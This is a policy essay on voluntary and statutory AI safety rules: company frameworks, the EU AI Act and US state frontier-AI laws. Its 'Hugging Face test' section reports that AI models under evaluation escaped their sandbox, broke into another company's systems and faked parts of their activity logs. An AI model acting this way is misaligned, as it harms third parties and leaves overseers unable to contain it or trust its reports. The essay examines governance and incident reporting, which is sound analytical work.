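It is hard to find out whether companies have implemented the safeguards in their frameworks, because the company usually does the testing and decides what the results mean. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index drew on a survey of the companies, whose answers no auditor has checked. Anthropic said it had fully implemented most of the safeguards in its framework. The index gives Meta the same status and lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress.

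Anthropic has at least admitted some failures. In October 2024, it reported that in the first year of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, so they might have understated the danger. Anthropic considered the safety risk minimal. It responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but a company supervised by a regulator would have had to persuade the regulator before changing the rule.

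A more serious question is whether a July 2026 security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which OpenAI has promised to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside safety experts told Fortune (2026) that it may have. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident crossed the threshold, and no one else has the authority to decide.

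### Rewriting the promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic (2026) says that its voluntary policy worked for the level it called ASL-3, which deals mainly with the risk of a model helping people of modest skill and resources to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet its own standard, the company built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy. Although this is Anthropic's own account, it is the best available evidence that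 a voluntary commitment made a developer do something it might otherwise have put off.

On 14 May 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the relevant threats did not warrant that protection, since few employees could steal a model and misuse by large numbers of users was more likely. The reasoning is respectable, but the timing is awkward because the company loosened the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

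Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. A later revision clarified that the company can pause whenever it sees fit, but did not commit it to doing so.

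Anthropic strengthened other parts. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. For some reports, it must also have outside experts review a nearly complete text and publish their criticisms, although in February no model was yet advanced enough to trigger that requirement. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the company lowered the obligation and slightly raised the delegation.

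*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. In Anthropic's defence, it had warned in every earlier version that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The Seoul text also allows changes that a company explains in public, and Anthropic explained this one at length. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably risky model made no exception for competition, and it is hard to see how a pledge that depends on rivals' behaviour still satisfies it.

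The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by adding conditions about competitors. The institute campaigns for tough action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so its letter grades are open to dispute. The institute also recorded improvements. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company, and Meta's has more detail on how it identifies risks.

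### Three additions in 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a voluntary review of models before release, when a check can still prevent harm. Companies may decline the review, but the government also has stronger powers. That same month, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release. This possibility gives developers a good reason to accept a voluntary review, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would predict.

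On 29 September 2026 six companies made the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its main addition is that rivals accepted the same terms together, which could reassure each of them that it won't carry the burden alone. The reassurance is limited, because the commitment has no enforcement mechanism and covers far fewer companies than the Seoul text. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December 2026 and are a few days old at most, so it is too early to tell whether companies will act on them.

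An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Joint Commitment as a step towards self-regulation. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and the Federation of American Scientists argue that pledges cannot replace law. Supporters of self-regulation can cite the ASL-3 safeguards and how quickly other developers copied Anthropic's framework, while critics can cite what happened to the promises to stop.

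### Does competition punish companies that keep their word?

Competition is the usual explanation for those weakened promises. Safeguards take money and time. A developer that stops to build them while others carry on loses customers and influence, and the others still release dangerous models. Anthropic adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that careful developers could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Each company might therefore refuse to stop first, even if it would prefer that everyone stop.

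The evidence that competition forces companies to break their commitments is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. Anthropic says that it implemented ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, and its competitors responded with similar frameworks, whereas they should have raced ahead if the argument were right. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals overtake it, has not yet arisen, so it gave up its promise in anticipation. The argument is also convenient for a company, since it lets the company say that rivals forced it to continue. And competition can't excuse a failure to publish a safety framework, which puts no developer at a serious disadvantage. Four of the original Seoul signatories still had not published one by December 2025, a year and a half after promising to.

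For the most expensive safeguards, though, the argument is probably right. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. No company can achieve that alone, however much it spends, and a long unilateral pause would clearly be costly.

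If competition is the obstacle to keeping voluntary commitments, a law that binds every developer should remove it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause. Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training runs, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

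David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich developer can absorb the cost of evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. But the proposal is aimed at frontier developers, so Anthropic would bear its costs from the first day, and Anthropic's policy says that such rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A company would ask for such a law whether it wanted to keep costly promises or keep newcomers out, so Amodei's call is consistent with either motive. The details will matter more than the motive, especially which companies the law covers and how much say they have in writing the tests.

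An American statute would also not bind foreign developers. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A national law can address the competition between the two companies, but it cannot meet that condition.

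## What happens when soft law is written into binding law?

The European Union and three American states have written voluntary AI rules into statute. The EU began with ethical principles and spent five years turning some of them into legal duties. California, New York and Illinois began with the safety frameworks that developers were already publishing, and made it mandatory to publish and follow one.

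### From the EU's ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set seven requirements. The AI Act of 2024 turned most of them into articles that bind companies. It also mentions all seven in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties.

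| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Place in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 covers the quality of data; existing data protection law covers most of the privacy |
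| Transparency | Article 13 (instructions for the businesses that use a system) and Article 50 (telling people when they are dealing with AI) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly in Article 10, which makes developers check their data for bias; wider participation in design is left to the recital and voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost entirely in the recital and voluntary codes, though developers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
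| Accountability | Spread over several articles on logs, quality management and penalties |

The requirements that became articles are mostly ones a company can document and an inspector can check. It is much harder to write an article that obliges a company to be good for society. Most of these articles also apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers.

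The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, complained in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that it had given up its "red lines". He had worked on a list of things nobody should do with AI in Europe, which included lethal autonomous weapons, state social scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, saying that the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group, had made sure the term came out. A section on long-term risks disappeared as well. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), the same lobbyist called the result a breakthrough by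 a very diverse group. Metzinger was not proud of the compromise, but he still thought it was the best text of its kind in the world.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act now bans. They include social scoring by companies as well as governments, emotion recognition at work, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The list does not include autonomous weapons because the Act excludes military systems. The Act also does not ban AI that escapes human control, although developers of the most advanced models must take measures against that risk.

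One of Metzinger's three examples became a prohibition, another became a duty to manage a risk, and the third fell outside the law. He was right about the guidelines, but they did not determine what the law would say. Unlike the expert group, which needed the agreement of the companies taking part, the legislature needed only a majority.

### Voluntary documents inside the Act

The Act leaves much of its detail to voluntary documents. For general-purpose AI models, the most important is the code of practice published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Act lets developers rely on the code to show that they meet their duties. Following the code provides good evidence of compliance, but not the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. For example, if a maker of hiring software follows a harmonised standard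 on human oversight, regulators must assume that it meets the oversight article unless they can show otherwise.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. (The more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in July 2026 signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.) When Mistral signed, it had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments. The 2025 code requires developers of the riskiest models to write one and give it to the Commission's AI Office, so Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see.

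Meta must still comply with the Act after refusing to sign the code, and it has to prove its compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. Meta also gives up a possible advantage if it breaks the rules, since the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These consequences are modest, and a company with plenty of lawyers can manage them. The code is still harder than the Seoul pledges, because the Act's duties bind even companies that refuse to sign.

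### Enforcement in Europe

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), it can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. This power matters for a small regulator because it can make the company produce the evidence.

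The regulator is also small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. A team that size can read many safety reports, but repeating the tests behind them for every leading developer and every new model would be much more work.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards, a form of soft law, were late. European standards bodies had been due to deliver them in 2025, and without them companies would have had to meet broad legal duties with little guidance on how. The postponement also covers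 most of the articles that grew out of the 2019 guidelines. Of the guidelines' seven requirements, transparency is the main one that already binds ordinary AI systems, since chatbots must now tell people that they are not human.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, was tougher than any such law a US state has since enacted. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep the ability to shut them down, and undergo yearly outside audits. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

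Newsom then convened a group of experts to study the issue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced, favoured a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a second bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The bill still included yearly audits in July, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final version did not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes their removal to industry lobbying.

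New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Caitlin Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, by contrast restored the outside audits that California had dropped.

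The table draws on comparisons by two law firms, Davis Polk and Latham & Watkins, the latter in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
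| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

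### Companies still write their own rules

All three laws work the same way. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and uses outside testers, but the company decides what to promise on each.

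Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testing before every release, and the company skips it once to meet a launch date. Under the Seoul commitments, it would risk some bad press. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, and publicly claiming that the tests took place would be a separate violation. The law also protects the safety staff who report it. But if the framework had promised only to consider outside testing, skipping it would not be a violation. The bill does not prescribe any particular standards, according to a California Assembly analysis, so a company has some reason to promise less.

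A company can also change its promise. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. The law allowed this because a developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a regulator to approve each company's rules, but the American laws don't require this. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, these laws greatly increase obligation but barely increase precision.

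Critics doubt that anyone would find out about a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's auditors should make violations easier to detect, because they must be financially independent of the developer and see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of their report. Still, an auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and a company can comply more easily if that framework is weak.

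The laws' defenders say it is too early for stricter rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence for better laws later. That is a sensible aim, and the law should be judged by whether it produces that evidence.

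### The Hugging Face test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the incident, even though a state collecting evidence would want to know about such an event.

The law requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody was hurt in this incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

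Lawyers and journalists have explained this differently. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, and that it was unclear whether the models had deceived anyone. There is less doubt about deception now, because outside investigators reported in late August, after the hearing, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The narrower reading is more convincing, and it makes California's answer look less certain than the official suggested.

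Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that a company has to report an incident only if it already knows how dangerous the incident was, even though reports are meant to help the state find that out. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same problem.

Wiener replied that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because that bill's definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Wiener was also running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right. He told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

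On 18 November the state published its own proposals, which are summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for every developer, replacing standards that companies choose. Independent testers would check models during training as well as before release, and companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has not yet passed these recommendations. If it does, California will have gone further than the bill Newsom vetoed, as well as restoring that bill's audits and shutdown capability.

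### Slow, lobbied, understaffed and perhaps pre-empted

Europe is the best evidence for the complaint that binding law is slow. Its first rules for high-risk AI will take effect more than eight and a half years after its ethics guidelines. California was much quicker, with SB 53 taking effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047 and the state proposing a major revision within the law's first year. Part of the difference is scope, since the AI Act covers uses from exam marking to robot surgery, while SB 53 covers a handful of companies. A narrow law that borrows existing practice can keep up reasonably well, though it also inherits that practice's weaknesses.

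Lobbying narrowed the laws in California and New York, but lobbyists also got the red lines removed from the EU's voluntary guidelines, so lobbying is a poor reason to prefer soft law. Legislators at least vote in public, and anyone can compare the drafts of a bill.

Understaffing is a more serious problem. New York's new oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before it must start enforcing the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which should help with funding but may not help them find people who can judge a safety test. In California, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The penalties are also small.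 A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, compared with the EU's 3%.

The federal government might also override the states. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 then created a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court removes them. The three state laws share their thresholds and most of their wording, so the White House's objection to a patchwork of conflicting laws is weak in their case. Latham & Watkins expect developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin. Each of the three laws also lets its state accept equivalent federal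 reporting rules in place of its own, but no such rules exist yet.

### Britain chooses principles first

Britain is deliberately putting soft law ahead of a statute. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, the UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

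There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British statute would have limited power over what they do at home. An agreed text could also give Parliament definitions to copy, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

But where voluntary texts led to statutes, somebody with the power to legislate had started to do so and used the text as material. The Compact lacks this so far. In Europe, a new Commission president promised legislation within months of the 2019 guidelines, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In California, a legislator already had a bill waiting when the experts reported, and could point to published frameworks that some companies followed and others didn't. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but no government bill has followed.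 Negotiators will also find it hard to agree on anything more exact than the existing OECD, G7 and Seoul texts, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. The Compact could improve a bill that ministers draft while they negotiate. But if ministers wait for the Compact before they start drafting, the governments least willing to accept limits on AI will in effect decide when Britain legislates.
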